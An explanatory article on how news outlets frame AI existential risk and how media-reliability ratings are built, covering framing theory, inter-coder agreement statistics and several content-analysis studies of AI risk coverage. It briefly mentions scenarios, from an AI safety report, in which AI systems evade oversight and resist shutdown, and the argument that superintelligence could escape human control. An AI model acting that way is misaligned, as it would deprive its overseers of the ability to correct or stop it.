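# How news media frame AI existential risk and how outlet reliability is rated

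## What a news frame is, what an outlet rating is, and how each is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Few people have the expertise to judge that possibility, and most rely on the news to understand AI, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) point out in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. Communication researchers study how the news portrays AI, mostly by sorting and counting articles. Rating services such as NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and AllSides instead grade whole news outlets for credibility, political leaning, or both.

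People who worry about existential risk from AI usually start from superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in practically every field. They argue that if companies build such systems before anyone knows how to make them pursue what people want, the systems could pursue something else, and people might be unable to stop them. Sceptics doubt that AI would escape human control this way, or think the danger is too speculative to rank above the harms AI already causes.

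Experts disagree about whether intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, are among those who think they could. Many of the experts who answered the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report covers scenarios in which AI systems evade oversight and resist shutdown. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, it cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely.

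Survey estimates of AI existential risk vary widely. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of a self-selected audience at a Harvard event, who averaged 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began. A journalist can therefore find an expert or a number to suit almost any story, and that choice is part of what researchers mean by framing.

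### Frames

The standard definition of framing comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American foreign news, civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral charge, and American support for the other side the remedy.

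Two invented openings show the same four functions at work on AI. Suppose that forty researchers publish a letter warning that superintelligence could end human life. One newspaper begins:

> Forty leading AI researchers warned on Tuesday that companies racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it and kill everyone on Earth. The researchers wrote that executives are gambling with other people's lives and that governments should stop the race by treaty.

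Another begins:

> Forty AI researchers, several of whom own shares in the biggest labs, revived an old science-fiction fear in a letter on Tuesday. Critics called the letter free advertising that distracts lawmakers from the loss of jobs and privacy, problems they could act on now.

| Entman's function | "Race" opening | "Hype" opening |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Superintelligence may kill everyone | Talk of doom crowds out present harms |
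| Cause | Competing companies | Researchers and firms that profit from attention |
| Moral judgement | Executives are reckless | The signatories are self-interested |
| Remedy | A treaty to halt the race | Laws on jobs and privacy |

The two openings could both be entirely true, but they differ in what the writer selected and whom the writer quoted. Researchers say people have "standing" when journalists treat them as sources whose interpretation is worth quoting, rather than only writing about them. The race opening gives standing to the signatories, and the hype opening gives it to their critics.

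Entman noted that a frame need not perform all four functions and that many sentences perform none. Omissions can matter as much as what is included, so an article that proposes no remedy still has a frame. Entman also distinguished scattering opposing facts through a text from challenging its dominant frame, so a contrary quotation near the end does not make an article balanced.

Early evidence that wording of this kind can influence people comes from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Entman retells. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the safe option as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same option was described as letting 400 people die. The effect may not be as large outside the laboratory, since people skim news articles and bring their own beliefs to them.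 Entman also warned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence the audience.

### Counting frames

Researchers use content analysis to find frames in large numbers of news items. They collect the items, define categories, and have human coders or software sort and count them. The choices they make before counting affect the result. Zai and colleagues, for instance, studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland over the two years to November 2022. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents but left out the abbreviations "AI" and "KI", which returned too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials.

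Readers have to check how studies define their frames before comparing figures. Zai and colleagues, for example, used six generic frames, meaning frames that recur across many technologies, such as economic consequences or ethics. They put extinction under "boon and bane", a frame that also covers euphoric predictions of a new age and, on the negative side, portrayals of AI as merely creepy. A count of that frame is therefore not a count of articles about existential risk. Zai and colleagues separately record whether a speaker is for or against AI, since people on either side can use the same frame, but even the "against" statements in this frame cover more than extinction.

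Software also makes errors. When Zai and colleagues compared human coding with an automated analysis of the same debate, the software identified topics fairly well but missed the positions that individual speakers took. It also overestimated politicians' standing because it counted everyone named in an article, whether or not the journalist quoted them.

### Agenda setting and correlation

Framing concerns how journalists cover a subject, while agenda setting concerns how much they cover it. The more prominence the news gives an issue, the more important the public is likely to think it is. In Bernard Cohen's classic formulation, the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

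In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw tested whether the issues voters considered important matched those the media covered most during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly committed to a candidate, what the main issues were, and compared the answers with the space and airtime that local and national media gave each issue. The correlation was +0.967.

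A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no such relation, to +1, where they rise together in a straight line. McCombs and Shaw noted that theirs did not prove the media set the agenda. Editors might have been following their readers, or both might have been following events. Later agenda-setting research also examined which attributes of an issue the news stresses. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) observe in *Agenda-Setting Research* that this brings it closer to the study of framing.

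Correlation also doesn't measure whether two rating services give outlets the same scores. Suppose one service gives three outlets 90, 70 and 50 points out of 100, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20. The correlation is a perfect +1 because the services rank and space the outlets identically, but their scores differ by 30 points for every outlet. An advertiser that rejects outlets scoring below 60 would buy from two of the three if it used the first service, but only one if it used the second.

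### What people mean by media bias

People who complain that the media are biased about AI might mean that an outlet favours one political side, gets facts wrong, or picks the wrong subjects, such as by running daily stories on chatbots and none on human extinction, or the reverse. An outlet can have one of these faults without the others. For example, an openly partisan magazine can be scrupulous about facts, and a newspaper that makes no factual errors can ignore a subject altogether.

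*A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes factuality, which is whether a piece of information is true, from bias, which has several dimensions. One scheme it describes, which D'Alessio and Allen built from 59 studies of American presidential elections, divides bias into gatekeeping (which stories editors select), coverage (how much space each side gets) and statement (the opinions that journalists insert into the reporting). Nakov and colleagues note that highly biased outlets are less likely to be factual, but this tendency across outlets does not justify inferring one fault from the other in a given case.

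Slant by selection is the hardest kind to catch. When a writer includes some true facts and drops others, checking the claims one by one finds no errors, so both invented openings above would pass a fact-check. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) argues that detecting this slant requires comparing the article with other selections the writer could have made.

People asked to rate "bias" may look for different things. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 Americans rate news articles for bias on a six-point scale and randomly varied the definition they were given. For language bias, ratings averaged 3.77 among people given a definition about word choice and 2.97 among those given one about demeaning labels. The definition mattered much less for political bias, where average ratings under definitions based on slant, coverage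 and framing were within 0.19 points of one another. Raters who shared a definition also agreed more about political bias than about any other kind, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.17 for language bias. People's understandings of political bias seem to be more alike than their understandings of other kinds, though a score of 0.56 still reflects considerable disagreement.

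### Outlets and articles

An outlet rating is a score or label for a whole news source, not for a single article or claim. The main reason to rate outlets is speed. Nakov and colleagues cite a finding that, for some very viral claims, more than half of the sharing happens within ten minutes of the first post, far too fast for anyone to check the claim. An outlet's record is available immediately, and an outlet that has published false stories before is more likely to do so again.

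Averaging limits what such a rating can reveal about any one subject. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 articles. Five are about existential risk from AI and average 20 points for accuracy, while the other 995 average 90. The overall average is 89.65. Software that profiles outlets often averages over articles in this way. Nakov and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the impact of outliers, but it is a drawback for a reader who cares about the outliers.

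Researchers nevertheless often apply an outlet's label to its articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted American articles on AI risks into left and right using Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of the website. This is a sensible way to compare groups of outlets, as long as the label isn't treated as a finding about a particular article. Developers who train software to detect biased articles sometimes use the same shortcut, and Nakov and colleagues warn that the software may learn to recognise the outlet instead of the bias.

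### Two meanings of reliability

Rating services often call a trustworthy outlet "reliable", but statisticians use "reliability" to mean how consistently a method gives the same result when different people apply it or when someone repeats it later. Here, "credibility score" means a service's verdict on an outlet, whether the service calls it reliability, factuality or trust, and "measurement reliability" means the consistency of a method. A method with high measurement reliability can still give an outlet a low credibility score.

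Measurements can be checked for consistency over time. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 under a statistical model of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. No teacher changes that much in a year, so the jump very probably came from an error in the measurement. A jump in a news outlet's score may reflect a real change, however, because an outlet can change owners or lose half its staff.

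Consistency between people is what content analysts usually report, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 articles and mark those that are about existential risk:

| | Coder B: existential risk | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: existential risk** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **Coder A: other** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

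They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 articles, an observed agreement of 0.85. Some of that would happen even if they never read a word. Coder A marks 25% of articles and coder B 30%, so by luck alone both would mark 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 of them and both would pass over 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

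A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland prefers a rule of thumb that counts 0.61 to 0.80 as good, but adds that what is good enough depends on the use. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, a coder who marked none of the 100 articles would get a kappa of exactly 0, despite agreeing with coder A on 75 of them.

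Kappa tends to be low when a category is rare, however well the coders do, as Bland shows. If two coders read 100 articles, they might both mark the same 2, each mark 2 more that the other does not, and both reject the remaining 94. They would agree on 96% of the articles, almost entirely because of the 94 they both rejected, yet kappa would be only about 0.48. Existential risk may well be a rare category in a broad sample of AI news, so a modest kappa does not prove that the coding was careless. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a useful companion figure, the agreement on positive cases alone, which is the number of articles both coders mark divided by the average number each marks. It is 20 / 27.5, or 0.73, in the table above and 2 / 4, or 0.50, in the rare case.

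### Validity

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. For example, two coders who both count every mention of killer robots as existential risk will have a high kappa, but their total will not measure coverage of existential risk. Validity is whether a score measures what its makers say it measures, and the usual vocabulary for it goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

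Content validity means that the material examined fairly represents everything the score is supposed to cover. A rating based on a handful of election stories, for example, has little content validity as a rating of an outlet's science coverage. Criterion validity means that the score matches an independent measure of the same quality, taken at the same time or later. A credibility score would show this if low-scoring outlets published more claims that fact-checkers find false. Construct validity means that the evidence as a whole supports reading the score as a measure of a quality that nobody can observe directly. It is used when no single outside measure is enough to validate the score.

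Credibility and bias are qualities of that sort, and arguably so is "good coverage of AI risk". For such qualities, validity is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that when two tests meant to measure the same quality fail to correlate, that result alone cannot show whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the concept of the quality itself.

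## What content analyses find about AI risk in the news

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found it in 7.24% of the articles that reported any harm from AI, or about 2.8% of all the AI articles they collected. In studies of other newspapers and years, the most comparable figures range from "a few articles" to 8.5%, though they still measure different things because the teams used different methods.

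### Coverage before ChatGPT

AI was a minor subject for newspapers until the 2010s. In 2017, Fast and Horvitz found that 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* was optimistic overall, with growing concern in the later years, according to *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019). *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that one of the growing concerns was losing control of AI. So the idea was in the news years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But a rising trend in one newspaper doesn't show how much of its AI coverage was about losing control.

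Chuan and colleagues searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times*, *USA Today* and *New York Post* for "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled 399 of the 2,485 articles they found, in proportion to the number from each newspaper and year. The *New York Times* had published more than half of the articles, so the sample draws heavily on it. Three graduate students coded the articles, and in a test on 40 of them, their agreement averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

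The coders gave each article one dominant topic. Business and economy was the most common, with 143 articles, and "threats" had 34, or 8.5%. The "threats" label could include dangers other than human extinction, so the share of articles mainly about existential risk was probably lower. However, an article about computer chips with one paragraph on extinction would not be counted under "threats".

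The coders also rated how specifically each article described the risks it raised. Journalists were more concrete about misuse, job losses and privacy than about any benefit of AI. They were vaguer about AI as a "runaway train" that nobody can stop and about threats to human existence, reporting that some people feared AI would end humanity but saying little about how it might happen.

More recently, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last year before ChatGPT. They included only articles that a news database listed under AI and that dealt with it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects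 for chance.

Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity. Vicsek and colleagues don't give the exact number, but it can't be more than ten, because their chart of every drawback that appeared in at least 5% of the articles doesn't include this one. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AI that matches people across most tasks) almost never appeared, and writers who used the terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Another 9% of articles mentioned unforeseen risks or a runaway train, and some of those may have been about losing control of AI.

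The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Power and regulation came up in 27%, and bias and inequality in 25%. Mass unemployment, a common topic of debate in the 2010s, appeared in only five articles.

Vicsek and colleagues call the tone of this coverage cautious, meaning that journalists were restrained about what AI could do, not alarmed by it. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Grand promises were rare, and disappointment with earlier promises was more common. The *New York Times*, for example, looked back on IBM's Watson as a lesson in hubris. Journalists who doubted that AI worked at all had little reason to discuss whether it might take over. The tone may have changed after the release of ChatGPT, when the number of AI articles in the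 same three newspapers rose sharply.

### Harms reported in 27 countries

The study by Allaham and colleagues covers January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of 2023. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for English-language articles containing any of 41 terms, then narrowed the results in several steps.

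| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Article contains one of the 41 terms | 1,218,058 |
| Publisher is on a list of national news outlets | 235,636 |
| Publisher has a suitable political rating | 163,314 |
| Researchers could download the text | 42,853 |
| Software found some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Software found at least one harm | 16,312 |
| Software found an existential risk | about 1,180 |

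The biggest losses after the second step came from paywalls and dead links, so the sample favours outlets that people can read for free. It spans 27 countries, but American outlets supplied 43% of the articles and no Latin American outlet supplied any. The political ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the researchers dropped outlets that it classes as questionable, conspiratorial, satirical or "pro-science". The study therefore doesn't show whether specialist science sites cover existential risk differently from general newspapers.

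To classify the harms, the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarise each harm in each article in one sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries. Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of these by hand, starting from a list of AI risks that other scholars had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The researchers added 16 kinds of risk that appeared repeatedly in the news articles but not in the policies. One was existential risk, defined as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilisation due to AI. The two researchers' agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is close to perfect.

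GPT-4o then sorted the whole collection, and the 1,060 hand-sorted summaries served as a test of its accuracy. For existential risk, its recall (the share of true cases it found) was 0.95, and its precision (the share of its finds that were true) was 0.75. The two researchers had put 38 summaries in the category. GPT-4o found 36 of them and added about 12 that the researchers had put elsewhere, for a total of 48. If it made the same errors throughout the collection, the true number of existential-risk summaries would be about a fifth lower than its count. This correction is rough because it is based on only 38 cases.

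The published instructions to GPT-4o also mistakenly define "existential threats" as inequalities in access to AI, a definition that belongs to another category. The researchers may have introduced the mistake only when they wrote up the paper. If GPT-4o did receive the wrong definition, it seems to have relied on the category's name, since it still found 36 of the 38 cases.

### Fifth of six, or ninth of twelve

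Allaham and colleagues found that existential risks were the fifth most common of six risk categories in articles that reported harm. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI in 14.2%, and content safety risks such as sexual deepfakes in 8.3%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.9%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms.

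The researchers started with twelve categories but dropped six because GPT-4o missed too many of the true cases. This was sensible, but it left only six categories in the ranking. Among all twelve, existential risk ranks ninth, with 1,647 of the 47,731 summaries (3.45%). The categories ahead of it include technical failures, poor governance, false information from chatbots and difficulties in using AI. This rank is approximate because GPT-4o classified several of the categories poorly.

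Grouping affects the ranking too. "Societal risks" combines six kinds of harm, among them damage to the economy, authoritarian use of AI and defamation, while existential risk stands alone. In the hand-sorted sample, before any grouping, existential risk was eighth of 30 kinds of harm. It had 38 summaries, against 37 for discrimination and bias. A newspaper reader who saw only the six-category chart would hardly guess that the two were level in that sample. (In GPT-4o's count of the whole collection, discrimination was well ahead, at 13.0% of the articles that reported harm.)

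The study therefore supports at least three answers to the question of how much coverage existential risk gets:

- 7.24% of the articles that report a harm from AI;
- about 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample;
- 3.45% of all the separate harms that GPT-4o summarised.

The first is suited to comparing existential risk with other dangers, and the second is the most useful for knowing how often a reader of AI news comes across existential risk.

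Allaham and colleagues conclude that news outlets focus more on present, tangible risks than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise. They call existential risk a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage, which seems fair. But they pool all 34 months, so we can't tell from their figure whether the warnings of 2023 raised the share, or for how long. According to Anthis and colleagues, another study of AI news, by Gilardi and colleagues, proposed existential risk as one of four competing narratives, alongside immediate societal risks, "balanced risks" and the case for accelerating AI. This is compatible with the small share that Allaham and colleagues found, because a narrative can be prominent in public argument while appearing in only a few per cent of articles.

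Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the harm-reporting articles from Europe and from the Middle East, and in 6.7% of those from North America. African outlets mentioned it least.

Coverage of existential risk also varied with the outlet's political leaning. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles, compared with 6.8% for outlets on the left. But outlets on the left mentioned environmental risks more often, in 2.4% of these articles compared with 0.7% on the right. Outlets at both ends of the scale reported more of nearly every kind of risk than those in the "least biased" group. Allaham and colleagues did not test whether these gaps could be due to chance, and they do not offer an explanation for them.

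The regional figures by political leaning are much less reliable. In Oceania, for example, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of articles, the highest figure in the study. But the sample contains very few right-leaning articles from that region, and three out of 13 would give the same percentage.

### Who gets quoted

News articles about AI usually include sources from business. Chuan and colleagues found business sources in 64.7% of the articles they studied and scientists in 29.1%. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles and found that about three quarters quoted someone from a company, while activists appeared in eight.

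Zai and colleagues report a much smaller role for business, at 13.4%, but they used a different measure, the share of interpretations of AI that each kind of speaker voiced. Their eleven coders read 1,588 newspaper articles from the two years before ChatGPT and recorded each interpretation and who voiced it. Journalists counted as speakers in their own articles and voiced 62.6% of the interpretations, compared with 11.5% for scientists and 3.2% for politicians. Excluding journalists, business voiced about 36% and scientists about 31%. Journalists therefore do most of the interpreting themselves, even though many articles quote a company.

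An article's tone is related to whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues separated people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who were building it, from everyone else. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, compared with 12% of those that quoted only outsiders or nobody. Costs dominated in 63% of the articles that quoted politicians or officials and in seven of the eight that quoted activists.

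Sources may not set an article's tone, because a reporter who already plans a critical article will look for critics, and a reporter covering a product launch will call the company. Journalists can also disagree with their sources. In the *New York Times*, drawbacks dominated 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, because the writers added their own criticism. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the figure was 7%.

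There is little evidence on whom the news quotes about existential risk. The closest measure is Zai and colleagues' "boon and bane" frame, which groups predictions of extinction with other extreme hopes and fears. Campaign groups, citizens and experts from outside science leaned towards the fearful side of this frame more than other speakers. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric. Scientists also appeared often in articles with this frame, but mostly on the hopeful side. All of this predates 2023, when heads of AI companies signed warnings of extinction, so a quotation from a business source is no longer necessarily reassuring.

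### Where software misreads the news

Reading 40,000 articles by hand is impractical, so the large studies rely on software. Zai and colleagues compared one kind of software with their human coders and found that the results differed widely on who has standing.

| Speaker | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
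| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The software looked for names and titles that were the subject of a sentence. Journalists seldom name themselves in their own articles, so the software missed most of them. Articles usually give politicians a title such as "president", so they are easy to find even when they aren't quoted.

Identifying frames was also difficult. A second program sorted the articles' vocabulary into 100 topics and labeled each topic's tone as positive, negative or neutral. Two of the researchers then assigned each topic to a frame based on its 15 most typical words. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.83), but they were judging only lists of words, and a human coder reading the articles could still find different frames in them.

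The program and the human coders both found that progress was the most common frame, at 29.6% and 35.5% respectively. But within that frame, the coders found mostly favourable views of AI, and the program found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the program judging the tone of word combinations without their context. A favourable article about software that detects deadly tumours, for example, would contain many negative words. Such a program could also misjudge an article about extinction, whether the writer believed in the danger or was mocking it.

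Newer language models such as GPT-4o take context into account, but they also make mistakes. Allaham and colleagues sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and judged that 97 described no real harm. GPT-4o recognised only about five of those 97 and assigned the rest to some category of harm. Software instructed to look for harms may report them where there are none.

Anthis and colleagues used a third approach on a much larger scale. They collected 371,312 articles from English-language newspapers around the world, from January 2018 to June 2024, and kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, about 84 words per article. Their software represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar uses lie close together, then finds clusters, which the researchers named.

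The cluster that Anthis and colleagues named "existential risk" contains words such as "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out", but it comes from Twitter posts, which they analysed separately. The closest newspaper cluster, "x-risk campaigns", mixes "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". Those last words suggest the movement against killer robots, which is mainly concerned with military uses of AI. A count of articles near this cluster would therefore be a poor measure of existential risk coverage, and they do not offer one. They used the clusters to find out which ideas were circulating and to prepare interview questions.

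Researchers held 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals (30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023) and identified three recurring disputes: whether people should design AI from the top down or let abilities emerge from data, whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. Existential risk is mostly part of the third dispute. The interviews also revealed reactions that counting words would not. One software engineer said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

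Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings about AI may lose their policy message as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to found the company. They present this loss of the policy message as a plausible mechanism and did not measure how often it happens in the news. One researcher coded all the interviews, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, and the professionals they interviewed are not a representative sample.

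### Why the figures differ

| Study | News items | Coding and agreement | Closest figure for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | People, 0.8 | "Threats" is the main topic of 8.5% |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | People, 0.70 for frames; also software | None, because extinction is part of a broader frame |
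| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, 2021–2022 | People, generally above 0.80 | "A few articles", under 5% |
| Allaham and colleagues | 42,853 articles, 168 outlets in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | GPT-4o, tested against two people who agreed at 0.97 | 7.24% of articles that report harm |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles, 2018–2024 | Software | None |

The teams used different indexes of agreement, so the scores in the table are only roughly comparable. The shares of articles that discuss existential risk differ partly because the teams used different search terms. Chuan and colleagues searched for one phrase. Allaham and colleagues used 41 terms, including "driverless car" and "virtual reality", and Anthis and colleagues included "robot" and "big data". Such broad terms lower the share by adding articles that are unlikely to discuss existential risk,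 such as one about a robot vacuum cleaner.

A content analysis can miss existential risk entirely if none of its categories cover it. If researchers have software look only for bias, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, it will miss extinction, however many articles discuss it. A broad category such as "threats" may lead researchers to overcount coverage of existential risk, because it can include articles about other dangers.

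The choice of outlets affects the results, even among three prestigious newspapers. Costs dominated in 50% of the *Washington Post* articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 43% of those in the *New York Times* and 27% of those in the *Wall Street Journal*. Almost half of the sample came from the *Journal* because it published more about AI. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would dominate in about 42% of articles and costs in about 40%, and the nine-point lead for benefits would nearly vanish. Both calculations are valid, but the original describes the three newspapers' combined coverage, while the reweighted one describes the average newspaper.

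Finally, the share depends on the unit that researchers count. Suppose ten articles each report five harms, and one of those 50 harms is extinction. Existential risk then appears in 10% of the articles but makes up 2% of the harms. If the coders give each article a single main topic, existential risk may well get 0%.

### What counting cannot show

The studies here counted articles but did not check them against the facts, so they provide no evidence on whether the coverage of existential risk was accurate. An article that explains why some researchers fear losing control of AI counts the same as one that invents a quotation from them.

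The figures also reveal little about prominence. Allaham and colleagues had GPT-4o list every harm in an article, so a passing remark in the last paragraph counts as much as a front-page headline. The 7.24% could also include articles that raised the idea of extinction only to reject it. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to leave out any danger that an article called unlikely, but the instructions to GPT-4o contain no such rule.

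The percentage of AI articles that mention existential risk can't show whether the topic gets too much or too little attention. That judgment depends on how serious one thinks the risk is, and experts disagree about that. A reader who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending human life may find it absurd that fewer than 3% of AI articles mention the possibility, while someone who considers the idea science fiction may think even 1% is too many.

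Content analysis can't show how coverage affects readers, which takes a different kind of study. Chuan and colleagues state that they do not assume news coverage causes public opinion. A content analysis also usually gives an article that millions of people read the same weight as one that hardly anyone opened.

None of these teams analysed articles published after October 2024, so their figures leave out two years in which AI advanced quickly, as well as the extinction warnings of September 2026.

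## How left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differ

Among American articles that report some harm from AI, those in right-wing outlets mention misuse and discrimination more often than those in left-wing outlets, and mention harm to jobs, equality and the environment less often. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham and colleagues, reports these findings from a comparison of news in six countries that also divided the American outlets by political leaning. The study offers much weaker evidence about existential risk, because the researchers counted it in the same category as ordinary software failures.

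### The six countries

Allaham and colleagues collected articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using the same news database and period as in their 27-country study. Their 40 search terms returned 921,057 links. They kept the 178,172 that led to sites on a list of news outlets. From these, they could download 31,252 articles. GPT-4o found harms in 12,385 of them, from 105 outlets. Almost two thirds of these articles were American, and only 206 were South African.

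GPT-4o also sorted the harms, 36,793 in all, into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk:

- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation, meaning falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently;
- malicious actors and misuse, such as propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks and fraud;
- human-computer interaction, such as relying on AI too much;
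- socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include job losses, inequality, weak regulation and energy use;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The researchers checked GPT-4o against 300 harms they had sorted by hand. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 out of 1. An article counts once in every domain it mentions.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common domain in the United States and South Africa, while misuse was the most common in the other four countries. The widest gap between countries was in socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.7% of South African articles and 25.2% of Israeli ones. Discrimination ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid may explain why Israeli and South African outlets stress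 discrimination, but they say they lack the local expertise to interpret national differences. The *Jerusalem Post* published 71% of the Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 72% of the South African ones, so the figures for each country mostly reflect one newspaper.

### The American comparison

Media Bias/Fact Check supplied the political labels. Allaham and colleagues applied them only to the American sample (7,983 articles from 69 outlets) because they knew American media best.

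| Group | Share of articles | Three largest outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12.25% | Mashable, Slate, Vox |
| Left-Center | 53.4% | Business Insider, *Washington Post*, CNBC |
| Least Biased | 5.8% | Benzinga, Channel NewsAsia, UPI |
| Right-Center | 22.6% | *Forbes*, *Fortune*, Fox Business |
| Right | 5.8% | Hot Air, NewsBusters, Daily Caller |

The paper lists the five largest outlets in each group but not how many outlets each group has. The five in the Least Biased group account for nearly all of its articles, and two of them, Channel NewsAsia and the *Economist*, are based in Singapore and London. Fox News's main website is not among the five largest in any group, so the comparison reveals little about the best-known right-wing outlet in the United States.

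The next table shows the four domains for which Allaham and colleagues report shares for both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The combined shares for the three middle groups are calculated from the published counts. The study did not report effect sizes, so the last column gives Cramér's V, calculated from its test results. Cramér's V ranges from 0 (no association between leaning and coverage) to 1 (a perfect association).

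| Domain | Left | Middle groups | Right | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 18.5% | 36.1% | 0.12 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 29.6% | 43.1% | 0.10 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 0.07 |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 19.2% | 20.8% | 0.04 |

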